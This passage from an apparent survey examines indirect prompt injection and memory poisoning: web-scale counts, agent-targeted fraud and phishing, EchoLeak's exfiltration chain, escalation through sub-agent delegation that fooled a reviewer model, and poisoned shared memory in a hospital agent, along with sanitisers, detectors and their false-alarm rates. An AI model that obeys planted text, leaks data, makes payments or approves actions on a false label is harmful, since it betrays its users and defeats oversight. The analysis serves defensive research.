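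These rates are far below many of those from laboratory attacks, probably partly because most of the injected texts are blunt orders of a kind that developers know well, and their writers had not tuned them to a particular system. Ye and colleagues showed in their experiments how much the wording around a command can matter. The web trials also test only summarising, in which the model has no tools. They measure how often today's common injections alter a summary, which is little evidence of what a careful attacker could do to an agent that can send mail or spend money.

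### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they could find only injections that use them. They report that 99% of their cases try to replace the model's current task, but most of their search terms describe exactly that, so the figure partly reflects the search method. The same applies to the small number of templates. The search would miss an injection in another language, in encoded text or in an image, as well as a polite request that doesn't mention earlier instructions. It also misses almost all knowledge poisoning, since a researcher can recognise a false account number only by knowing the correct one.

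Common Crawl also contains little from behind login pages, and it doesn't cover private mail or a company's shared folders. A site can also show its planted text only to visitors it recognises as AI agents and give everyone else a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound. They note that Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes obfuscated and dynamically changing injections, but the report doesn't estimate how common these are.

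Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of injections, used Gemini to check whether each suspicious text belonged to the document around it, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, instructions to add helpful context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that sends endless text. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. The researchers saw few signs of the advanced methods that security specialists had published in 2025.

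Google also repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. The post gives no counts, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Each edition holds between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't explain in the post whether the comparison adjusts for differences in size. The increase is a reason to keep measuring, but a comparison of two dates three months apart isn't enough to establish a trend.

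### Fraud aimed at agents

Security companies have looked for individual attacks rather than overall numbers. They sell protection against the attacks they report, so they have a reason to present each finding as serious, but they also see traffic that academic researchers don't.

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten planted texts that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites and published in April 2026. The most worrying contains complete instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another directs donations to a payment link, and a third is a command for a programming assistant to delete files. Sewani takes the detail of the PayPal text as a sign that its author meant it for immediate use. Sewani does not report that anyone tested any of the ten texts on a model or made a payment.

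Several of the others look like jokes or protests. One asks the model to refuse to discuss a page for copyright reasons and write a poem about corn instead. Another, in the footer of a personal site, asks the model to credit the author and mention cows repeatedly. Sewani interprets a comment labelled "AI funnies" as camouflage designed to pass for a developer's note, but the label may be accurate.

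Sewani also takes repeated wording across several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found much more repetition, but regard it as evidence of a routine practice and see no proof of coordination. People copy jokes and server settings, which would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two company reports and concludes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

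*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by researchers at Zscaler, another security company, describes a fraud that is harder to dismiss. A site posed as the documentation of a programming library. The scammers had filled the page with keywords so that it would rank well when a developer, or a developer's agent, searched for help. Hidden text and machine-readable descriptions presented a $3 licence as the solution to an error message. Anyone who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake access key. The page made the same offer openly to human visitors. The researchers traced similar sites through ten projects under one GitHub account.

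The small price may be deliberate. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told SC Media that payments of one to five dollars could be small enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within a typical agent's spending limits.

Zscaler then built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and sent it to the site in a closed test environment with no real money. Of the 26 models tested in the agent, four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and was instructed to operate independently, so the test shows what can happen under permissive conditions. The report doesn't give the number of attempts per model, so the result is hard to turn into a rate.

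A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text declared the imitation to be the official address and told models to rank it first. Here Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy and varied the other pages they received:

| Pages supplied to the model | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None |
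| The fake site and other web sources, without the official one | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

When the models could compare the fake with the original, every one of them rejected it. This fits what De Stefano and colleagues found, that clean documents with the correct information weaken an attack. It also suggests that an attacker could gain by choosing subjects on which an agent will find no official page, such as the nonexistent licence, which no honest site would have reason to discuss.

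### Planted text in mail

Email gives an outsider a more direct route than the web because the sender chooses the recipient and doesn't need a search engine to deliver the text. On October 7, 2026, the security company Barracuda published an analysis of a phishing email aimed at both an employee and the employee's AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the email came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It carried a password-protected attachment meant for the employee, which would lead to stolen credentials or malware, and hidden instructions that could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent.

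An employee who distrusts an unexpected attachment may still trust the assistant's summary of it, because the summary comes from their employer's own software. Barracuda also describes an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false task to change a supplier's payment details. The employee would then make the transfer. Barracuda did not report how widespread the campaign was, and the coverage does not mention any assistant following the instructions or any employee losing money.

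Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing messages padded with harmless text that the recipient can't see. Senders add the text so that a filter will classify the message as innocent. IT Brew gives the examples of a sportswear newsletter and an entire romance novel in tiny type, though its source had not seen the method work against an AI-based filter. The senders hope to influence a model but give it no instructions, so counting these messages as indirect prompt injections would greatly inflate the total.

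Laboratory work shows that the attack on summaries is feasible. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (August 2026) describes a test at Forcepoint in which hidden text took control of an email summariser every time. Gibney set the criteria for success before running the test, which prevents a generous reading of the answers afterwards. But the summariser had no protections, so the result doesn't apply to commercial products that filter their input.

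### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that answers questions using an organisation's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives their account. "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open an attachment or follow a link.

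The attack starts with one email sent to an employee from outside the organisation. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it can search received mail. If the employee later asks a question and the search returns that email, its text enters the context window alongside the organisation's private documents. The email contains instructions for the model to take private information from the window and write it into a web address. A request to that address then sends the information to a server the attacker controls.

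Each step uses an ordinary function of the product. The assistant has to read mail to answer questions about it, and links in an answer are useful. Microsoft had added protections, including a classifier that looks for planted instructions and a mechanism that removes suspicious links. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls the attack a chain because it had to get past several of these in succession.

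Ravia calls the underlying problem an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from an untrusted outsider leads the model to use data the outsider has no right to see. The software developer Willison (2025) describes the same pattern as a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. He had already seen attacks of this general kind on a dozen products, in which data leaked when a user clicked a link.

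Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft acknowledged in its advisory that an unauthorised attacker could have used it to obtain information over a network. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that customers did not have to do anything and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

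Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The term means that the flaw was in a product companies were using at the time, not that a criminal used the flaw or that a company lost data.

### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

Choi and colleagues' agent data injection belongs in the same category as EchoLeak because the researchers planted the text. Strangers planted it in the fraud and phishing cases, but there is either no evidence that a model would obey the text or only evidence from tests.

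| Case | Who planted the text | Evidence that a model followed it | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Researchers | Demonstration on a commercial product | None known |
| Agent data injection, July 2026 | Researchers | Demonstrations on commercial agents | None known |
| Fake programming library, 2026 | Unknown fraudsters | 4 of 26 models in Zscaler's own agent | None shown |
| Phishing mail, October 2026 | Unknown fraudsters | None reported | None reported |

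The fake library case shows how easily reports can blur these differences. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but Zscaler noted that they were larger than the price on the site and may have come from earlier frauds. Its report does not link them to an agent. Yet OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated and appears to present payments made in a test environment as real. Anyone counting incidents from such a database would include this case as confirmed harm.

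Prompt injection does seem to have had victims outside the laboratory. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), a French-language post published in May by the security company Darktrace, puts the number of attested victims at a handful. This low figure is more believable because Darktrace sells mail protection and would gain from a higher one.

The true number of attacks could be higher, because victims may not notice much when one succeeds. A distorted summary looks like a normal answer to the employee who reads it, and a company that discovers a leak may not disclose it. To establish the cause, an investigator needs a copy of the planted text as it was on the day of the attack and a record that the model received it. The harness may have deleted that record to save space, and the site's owner may have changed the page since.

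## What happens when injected text is saved and read again?

A model may copy part of a tool result somewhere else before the harness deletes it. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content that a system stores and later loads for another task. The attacker needs to reach the model only once, and the effect can appear weeks later in a conversation that contains no outside document.

### How text gets stored

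*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways that text enters an agent's long-term memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. In the first, the agent obeys a planted command to remember something. The other three need no such command. The agent may follow its developer's standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, or it may save a summary when the context window fills up or a session ends. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill.

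Injected text can get into summaries because the prompts that request them rarely tell the model to treat outside text differently from the user's words. The model keeps what seems important, such as a claim that recurs in several documents. An outsider can also influence when the summary is made, since a long document helps fill the context window and trigger the summary while the planted text is still in it.

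Injected text can also be read again if an agent with permission to edit files writes it into a project instruction file. Within a single session, this can happen when the main agent reads a file containing injected text and passes that part to another agent as a task.

### A preference the employee never had

Suppose the employee asks the company's assistant in March how to claim for a trip booked through an agency. The assistant finds a file in the supplier folder. An attacker with a stolen password has written in the file that travellers send such claims to a mail address, which the attacker controls.

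| Time | Text | Role | Source given with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, during the search | The supplier's file, with the attacker's address | Tool | Supplier folder |
| March, end of the session | A note that the employee prefers to send agency claims to that address | Written by the model | None |
| April, start of a new session | The same note, in a list of the user's preferences | System | None |
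| April, a minute later | A request to submit the claim for the latest trip | User | The employee |

The assistant then mails the claim and its receipts to the attacker. It may not search the finance handbook, because the note already contains the answer. A filter that checks April's input for commands would find only the employee's request and a harmless-looking preference.

The text has also gained authority, moving from the lowest-ranked role in the instruction hierarchy in March to the highest-ranked in April. Whether this happens depends on the harness. Dash and colleagues examined two agent systems, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw loads a memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

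### When Context Gets Root

In August 2026, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, gave this change of role a definition and measured its effects in six coding harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode. They rank text at three levels, tool < user < system-effective, where the last covers system prompts and anything else the harness places above the user's messages. Let $P(c)$ be the level at which some content $c$ first reaches the model, and $P^{(k)}_{\mathrm{har}}(c)$ the level the harness gives it after rebuilding the context $k$ times. Instruction privilege escalation occurs when

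$$P^{(k)}_{\mathrm{har}}(c)>P(c).$$

In the travel example, the label on the supplier's text rises from tool to system-effective. Escalation is defined only by this change in label, so it can occur even if the model then does nothing harmful.

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI load instruction files at the user level, while Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode load them above the user level. An ordinary project file that the agent opens with a tool stays at the tool level.

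In the main experiment, the researchers planted text in a software project that the agent had to set up. They defined 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a key or deleting a database, and allowed ten attempts at each. Three existing injection methods, which left the text at the tool level, achieved 9 of the 78 combinations of harness and goal. The new attack got the main agent to delegate the harmful step to a sub-agent, whose harness presented the task as a user message. This attack achieved all 78 combinations, though not on every attempt. The success rate per attempt ranged from 32% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex.

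Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code can also have a second model review each action before it runs. This review blocked every attack at the tool level, but delegation again achieved all 13 goals in all three systems. In one case, the reviewer rated an action as high risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action." The user had not approved anything, but the reviewer had received the main agent's message labeled as the user's.

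That case is direct evidence that a false label can mislead a reviewer. The evidence about the sub-agents is less clear because delegation changes more than the role. A sub-agent also starts with a short task and without the suspicious file that the main agent read. To isolate the effect of the role, the researchers would have to give a sub-agent the same short text under a tool label.

They also planted instructions for a custom sub-agent, which the harness later loaded as a system prompt. When these instructions openly contained the harmful code, the attack succeeded in 46 of 78 combinations without a reviewer. It succeeded in all 13 combinations on OpenCode and none on Claude Code. When the code was in a separate script, the attack succeeded in all 78, but hiding the code may explain much of that increase. Laddha and colleagues likewise found that the system role strengthens an instruction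 far more on some models than on others.

Stored goals and scheduled tasks produced the same change of role, because a harness later sends the saved text back as a user message. The attack achieved all 13 attack goals in each of the four combinations of harness and feature that He and colleagues tested. They propose no defence and report no response from the harnesses' makers.

### Planting memories by asking questions

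An attacker may not need a document if many users share one memory. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that save past questions with the reasoning behind the answers, then retrieve similar records as examples for new questions. The attacker is an ordinary user who wants questions about one hospital patient to return another patient's data.

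The attacker asks normal questions about one patient and adds a false claim that the patient's records have moved to another patient's number. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the system saves the exchange. Over several rounds, the attacker shortens the claim until it is gone, but the agent keeps substituting the second patient's number because it follows its own earlier examples. The saved exchanges then include innocent questions answered with this false reasoning. When a doctor asks about the first patient, the system retrieves such exchanges and the model imitates them.

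Dong and colleagues tried this with medical, shopping and question-answering agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a corrupted record, and 76.8% of later questions from other users received the attacker's reasoning. The second figure ranged from 57% for patient numbers to 99% for one shopping agent.

Later work found that the attack depends heavily on what the memory already contains. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the hospital attack with 50 wordings of the false claim:

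| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory, three records retrieved | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records, three retrieved | about 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records, ten retrieved | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six genuine records in Sunil and colleagues' test concerned the targeted patient. Dong and colleagues had also mixed harmless records into the memory, but none about the person or item under attack. Raising the number of unrelated questions from 25 to 100 in their study cut the attack's success from 69% to 31% for patient numbers but had little effect for medication or shopping. Genuine records on the same subject may therefore protect a memory by competing with the planted ones for retrieval, much as clean passages do in a document search. This explanation is tentative because Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, fewer planted questions and a search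 that compares spelling rather than meaning.

### Planting memories from outside

A personal assistant usually has one user, so an outsider needs another route, such as email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied attackers who can send mail but cannot open the assistant or its memory. In their example, the attacker claims by email that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant saves the new address and later sends the colleague's mail there. Across five agent designs and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted texts, and about 60% took effect in a later task.

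Dash and colleagues measured storage and later effect separately in 3,240 cases. Giving each type of attack equal weight, one can multiply the two rates to estimate how often a planted text was both saved and acted on:

| Agent system | Planted text saved | Later effect, if saved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| HERMES | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

Both systems ran the same model, gpt-oss-120b, so the harness accounts for the difference. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory automatically. The gap was widest for plausible statements without any command, of which HERMES saved 64.5% and OpenClaw 8.3%. The rates were higher for repeated claims that entered memory through a summary, at 85% for HERMES and 45% for OpenClaw. In many cases, the researchers supplied the outside text in a labelled block beside the user's request, so the agent didn't have to fetch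 it.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten undefended agents and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's aim. Memories written from tool results or other agents' messages did more damage than those written from user input, which supports the concern about outside sources. Chang and colleagues' mailbox test also pointed to messages between agents as a weak spot.

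### Companies that ask to be remembered

Businesses have begun to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found, in 60 days, 50 different prompts that did this. They came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law.

The prompts were typically behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also contained passages of advertising copy. All the senders were real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software for adding such buttons is available online.

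Unlike the supplier's file, this text arrives as the user's own message, so the model has no reason to give it low priority. A correct role label wouldn't show that a marketing department wrote it.

Microsoft documented attempts but didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether any recommendation changed. It said only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviour in Copilot could no longer be reproduced. Its example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The sample came from email, so it can't show how common the buttons are on the web.

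### Remedies for stored text

Researchers have studied how to attack stored text far more than how to protect it. Xu and colleagues count 42 poisoning papers in their survey, but only four papers whose main defence protects the stored knowledge itself.

**Keeping the source with every entry** would directly address the change of role. If the March note carried the label "supplier folder", the harness could load it at the tool level or refuse to use it for payments and addresses. Dash and colleagues recommend such records but didn't test them. A summary that combines several sources would need the level of its least trusted one, which could demote the user's wishes along with the planted text. Similarly, a sub-agent may ignore a legitimate delegated task that arrives with a tool label. The harness would have to separate what the user requested from what a file contributed. For Microsoft's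 buttons, it would also have to record that the request came from a link.

**Asking before saving** lets the user reject the false preference, but only if the question shows where it came from. An employee who sees just the address may assume the assistant found it in the handbook. Approval can also be accidental. Dash and colleagues tested planted text that told the agent to save something once the user gave a common affirmative reply, and the agents saved it in 68% of cases on OpenClaw and 76% on HERMES. Where users share a memory, the person who approves an entry may be the attacker.

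Software can check saved entries so that the user doesn't have to, but results are mixed. Torres and colleagues combined rules about what an agent may save with a second check at retrieval, and report much lower attack success with little loss of usefulness. In *MemPoison*, cleaning the memory reduced attack success to 27% overall, but only to 37% at the highest of three difficulty levels. Sunil and colleagues had a model give each entry a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, 54 of which were poisoned. Every accepted entry had the maximum score, so the score measured the model's confidence and did not protect against well-worded falsehoods.

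**Expiry** limits how long a planted entry lasts. As an invented example, suppose an entry's trust score starts at 1 and falls by 10% a week, and the system ignores anything below 0.5. The score is about 0.53 after six weeks and 0.48 after seven, so the March note would still be active when the employee files the April claim. Faster expiry would also erase real preferences sooner. Sunil and colleagues built in this kind of decay, but it removed no poisoned entries in either run because one stored nothing and the other stored only entries with perfect scores. Dong and colleagues add that an attacker can plant a record shortly before the victim's question.

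Some products already let users review and delete saved memories. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can delete memories one by one or switch the feature off. Microsoft advises people to check the list and clear it occasionally, but acknowledges that they may not realise anything is wrong or know where to look. A false preference about expense claims would look ordinary in that list. Even if the user deletes it, the supplier's file remains, so the assistant could read the file and save the note again the next time someone asks about an agency trip.

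## Can injected text be caught before the model reads it?

The supplier's file would do no harm if the harness removed the planted text, or set the whole file aside, before the model read it. Developers use cleaning and detection for this. Cleaning means deleting the parts of a document that a human reader wouldn't see, whatever they contain. Detection means examining the words to try to tell whether they are an attack.

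### Removing what a reader cannot see

To clean a web page, a program called a sanitiser first edits the markup, deleting elements that the styling hides or places off the screen, along with comments and descriptive attributes that the task doesn't need. Unicode normalisation then deletes zero-width characters and converts many unusual variants of letters and digits to a standard form.

The sanitiser has to run before the markup is removed, because the markup shows which words were hidden. Khodayari and colleagues, whose models followed injections most often in plain text, suggest that invisibility can itself be a warning sign. The sanitiser also does not need to judge what the text means, so it will delete a hidden command however an attacker words it.

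Some hidden parts carry meaning, however. A picture's alternative text, which screen readers read aloud to blind visitors, may be the only description of a chart. If the travel agency's page shows a sample invoice as an image, the alternative text may be the only text that explains which number is the booking reference. ARIA labels, also meant for screen readers, explain what a button with no visible text does. Many sites hide the answers to common questions until the visitor clicks on a question. Persian spelling uses a zero-width character inside some words, and a common form of normalisation turns 10² into 102.

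### The OpenRAG-Soc benchmark

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* introduced OpenRAG-Soc in January 2026, a benchmark that follows web text from ingestion to the final answer. Its corpus contains 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions planted in five kinds of carrier. About half of the pages are visible variants. The system retrieves five passages by default and passes them to one of four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in the passages. The table shows how often the models followed the planted instructions anyway.

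| Carrier | No defence | Sanitising | Normalisation | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Alternative text of images | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Characters with no width | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

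Sanitising helped with hidden elements, off-screen text and alternative text, and normalisation helped with zero-width characters. Neither did much about ARIA labels, perhaps because sanitisers often keep attributes that screen readers need.

The last column overstates the effect of cleaning because it also includes a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a passage. Averaging the results of the better cleaning step for each carrier gives about 10%, a rough estimate of what the two steps would achieve together. The citation rule would then account for the rest of the drop to 4.7%. Of the attacks that still succeeded after the defences, 49% used commands in the visible body text, which cleaning deliberately leaves in place.

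The two cleaning steps reduced performance only slightly on this corpus. With both in place, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.462 to 0.450. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, so a system that always ranked a relevant passage first would score 1. The share of questions that the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. Sanitising added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalisation added five. A corpus of social pages may contain few charts or formulas, so the loss could be greater on corpora that contain more of them.

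The attacks in the table were fixed in advance. The researchers also compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones on 2,350 real blogs, documentation pages and forums. With adaptive attacks, the success rate rose from 22.7% to 28.9% without a defence, from 12.0% to 15.8% with sanitising, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all defences. They did not test an attacker who knows the system's full prompt, so 5.4% is not an upper limit.

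### Rules, classifiers and judges

Detectors can also check visible text. The simplest use pattern rules, which search for phrases typical of injections and allow for small variations. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts a text to a standard form and then compares it with a library of such phrases. Depending on the strength of the match, the system passes the text on with a warning, replaces the matching words or blocks the text. The comparison takes about two milliseconds.

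Rules work best against text that people copy, so Khodayari and colleagues recommend that defenders start with the few templates behind most injections. But rules can miss a command disguised as a suggestion. Ahmed and colleagues examined 32 attacks that had got past all of their system's defences, and eight used such suggestions in a retrieved document. One suggestion, at the end of an answer to a common question, proposed a different style of reply.

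A trained classifier is a small neural network that learns from examples of harmless and injected text. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold increases recall, the share of attacks that the classifier flags, but also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags. Ahmed and colleagues' classifier caught 72% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5.1% and took about 18 milliseconds. These figures come from fixed attacks and from a test on users' questions, so they may not hold for retrieved documents.

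The third method uses a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the passage, perhaps with the surrounding text or the user's question, and decides whether an instruction in it is out of place. Google used Gemini this way to sort its matches from Common Crawl. *DataFilter*, the system in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), uses a language model to remove the injected instructions and return the rest of the text. A judge can recognise a reworded command that no rule covers, but it also has to read the attacker's text, which can include a command addressed to the judge.

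### An October 2026 detector for retrieved passages

A sentence such as "Delete all previous output" is normal in the manual for a disk program but suspicious in a news report. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) therefore reads the user's question together with the retrieved text. It is a language model with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own computers. It writes a short explanation, then labels the pair as safe, suspicious or malicious.

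The training data are synthetic. A 35-billion-parameter model wrote and labelled 5,233 pairs of question and text, and a 120-billion-parameter model from a different developer labelled them again without access to the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 95% of the pairs, and only those pairs went into the training set and the main test. A second test used 120 matched pairs of texts in which the same sentence is harmless in one text and an attack in the other. A detector passes a pair only if it labels both texts correctly.

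| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Both texts of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Rai's model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Rai's model after training | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

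A detector's recall means little without its false positive rate. Prompt-Guard, for example, caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged more than two thirds of the harmless texts, many of which were ordinary instructions. Llama Guard did badly on both measures, but Meta built it to recognise harmful content in general.

The comparison favours Rai's own model, because the same generator produced its training data and the test. The documents differ, but some attack templates recur in both. Rai tested only attacks fixed in advance, not adaptive ones. Without the user's question, the model still caught 98.7% of the attacks, but false alarms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, so the question helps mainly with ambiguous texts. Writing the explanation also makes the detector slow, at about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per request.

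### Eight injections in a million pages

A false-alarm rate of 2.6%, or even 1%, may look low in a test where about half the texts are attacks. In normal use, attacks are much rarer: about eight pages per million in the part of Common Crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched. Let $\pi$ be the share of texts that contain an injection, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The probability that a flagged text really contains an injection is

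$$P(\text{injection}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. In a million pages, it would flag about eight real injections and 10,000 harmless pages, so only about one flag in 1,260 would be correct. The table adds two invented rates for a targeted mailbox.

| Source | Real cases flagged, per million texts | Harmless texts flagged, per million | Share of flags that are real |
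|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 8 injections per million | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |
| Mailbox, one message in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Mailbox, one message in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

The web count is a lower bound, but even with ten times as many injections, more than 99% of the flags would still be false. The same detector could be quite useful for a mailbox under attack. A developer therefore needs an estimate of how often attacks arrive, which few organisations have.

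On the open web, even a false-alarm rate near 0.001% can produce more false matches than real ones. Khodayari and colleagues' keyword search matched 20,350 pages, and they rejected more than half after checking, which is about nine false matches per million pages searched. Researchers can't establish such a low rate with a small test. In Rai's main test, the detector flagged about nine of 342 harmless texts, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly lie between 1.4% and 4.9%.

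The mix of texts in a test also affects the F1 score, a common summary of a detector's quality. It combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are real:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The imaginary detector with 99% recall and 1% false alarms would score 0.99 if half the test texts were attacks, but about 0.002 on Common Crawl. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an October re-evaluation of detectors on the outputs of agents' tools, therefore also reports recall with the threshold set for 1% false alarms. The threshold comes from the same harmless texts used in the evaluation. This favours the detectors, because a company has to choose a threshold before the texts arrive.

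### Long documents and texts about injection

Some detectors divide a document into short windows and flag the whole document if any window scores too high, so longer documents are more likely to cause false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the document has a 98% chance. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the developer would have to lower the rate per window to about 0.0025%. These figures assume that the windows' errors are independent. Neighbouring windows often contain similar text, so the document's real rate is probably below 98%, but a threshold that suits short messages can still cause too many false alarms on long reports.

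How much a false alarm matters depends on what the harness does next. If a person has to review every flagged page, 10,000 alerts per million pages would probably make the eight real ones hard to spot. If the harness drops flagged passages, losing one harmless passage in a hundred may hardly affect the answers, as long as the losses are spread evenly.

Text that contains typical injection phrases is often harmless. When Google first searched Common Crawl for such phrases, most of the matches were research papers, educational posts, security articles and other harmless texts about prompt injection. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that trained detectors have a similar problem. They were almost certain that harmless texts were attacks when the texts used computer security vocabulary, even though they gave no order to override anything. For the three detectors whose thresholds were varied across the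 full range, no threshold gave both a high F1 score and a false-alarm rate within a lenient 10% target on such texts. A detector could therefore block documents that a company's security staff need when they ask the assistant a security question.

### Detectors against adaptive attacks

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that researchers wrote before they chose the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) instead reports adaptive tests of several detectors. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's PromptGuard and the commercial product Model Armor when these were screening input to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human participants in a competition also found hundreds of successful attacks. According to the paper, some successful texts look so ordinary out of context that a detector couldn't flag them without many more false alarms.

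*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* reports a similar result for PromptGuard. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 94% of the time with PromptGuard. Attacks that people wrote to target DataFilter itself succeeded less than 1% of the time, but on a different and simpler set of tasks. Hand-written attacks are also a weaker test than automated ones.

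The automated attacks assume an attacker who knows the system and its defences, an assumption the DataFilter paper calls unrealistic but useful as a worst case. Someone who uploads one file to a supplier folder and never learns what happened to it has far less information. Detectors can therefore still stop much of the copied injection text common on the web. But a high score on fixed attacks is poor evidence that a detector will stop a determined attacker, as Chang and colleagues also found when a small change defeated their perplexity filter.

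### Statements without instructions

Rai also ran the new detector on 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG. It flagged two, or 0.7%, and the pattern rules flagged none. The same small model had flagged 14.3% before it was trained on injections. That training apparently made it respond mainly to commands and claims of authority, which the passages lacked. Rai concludes that a system needs a separate fact check.

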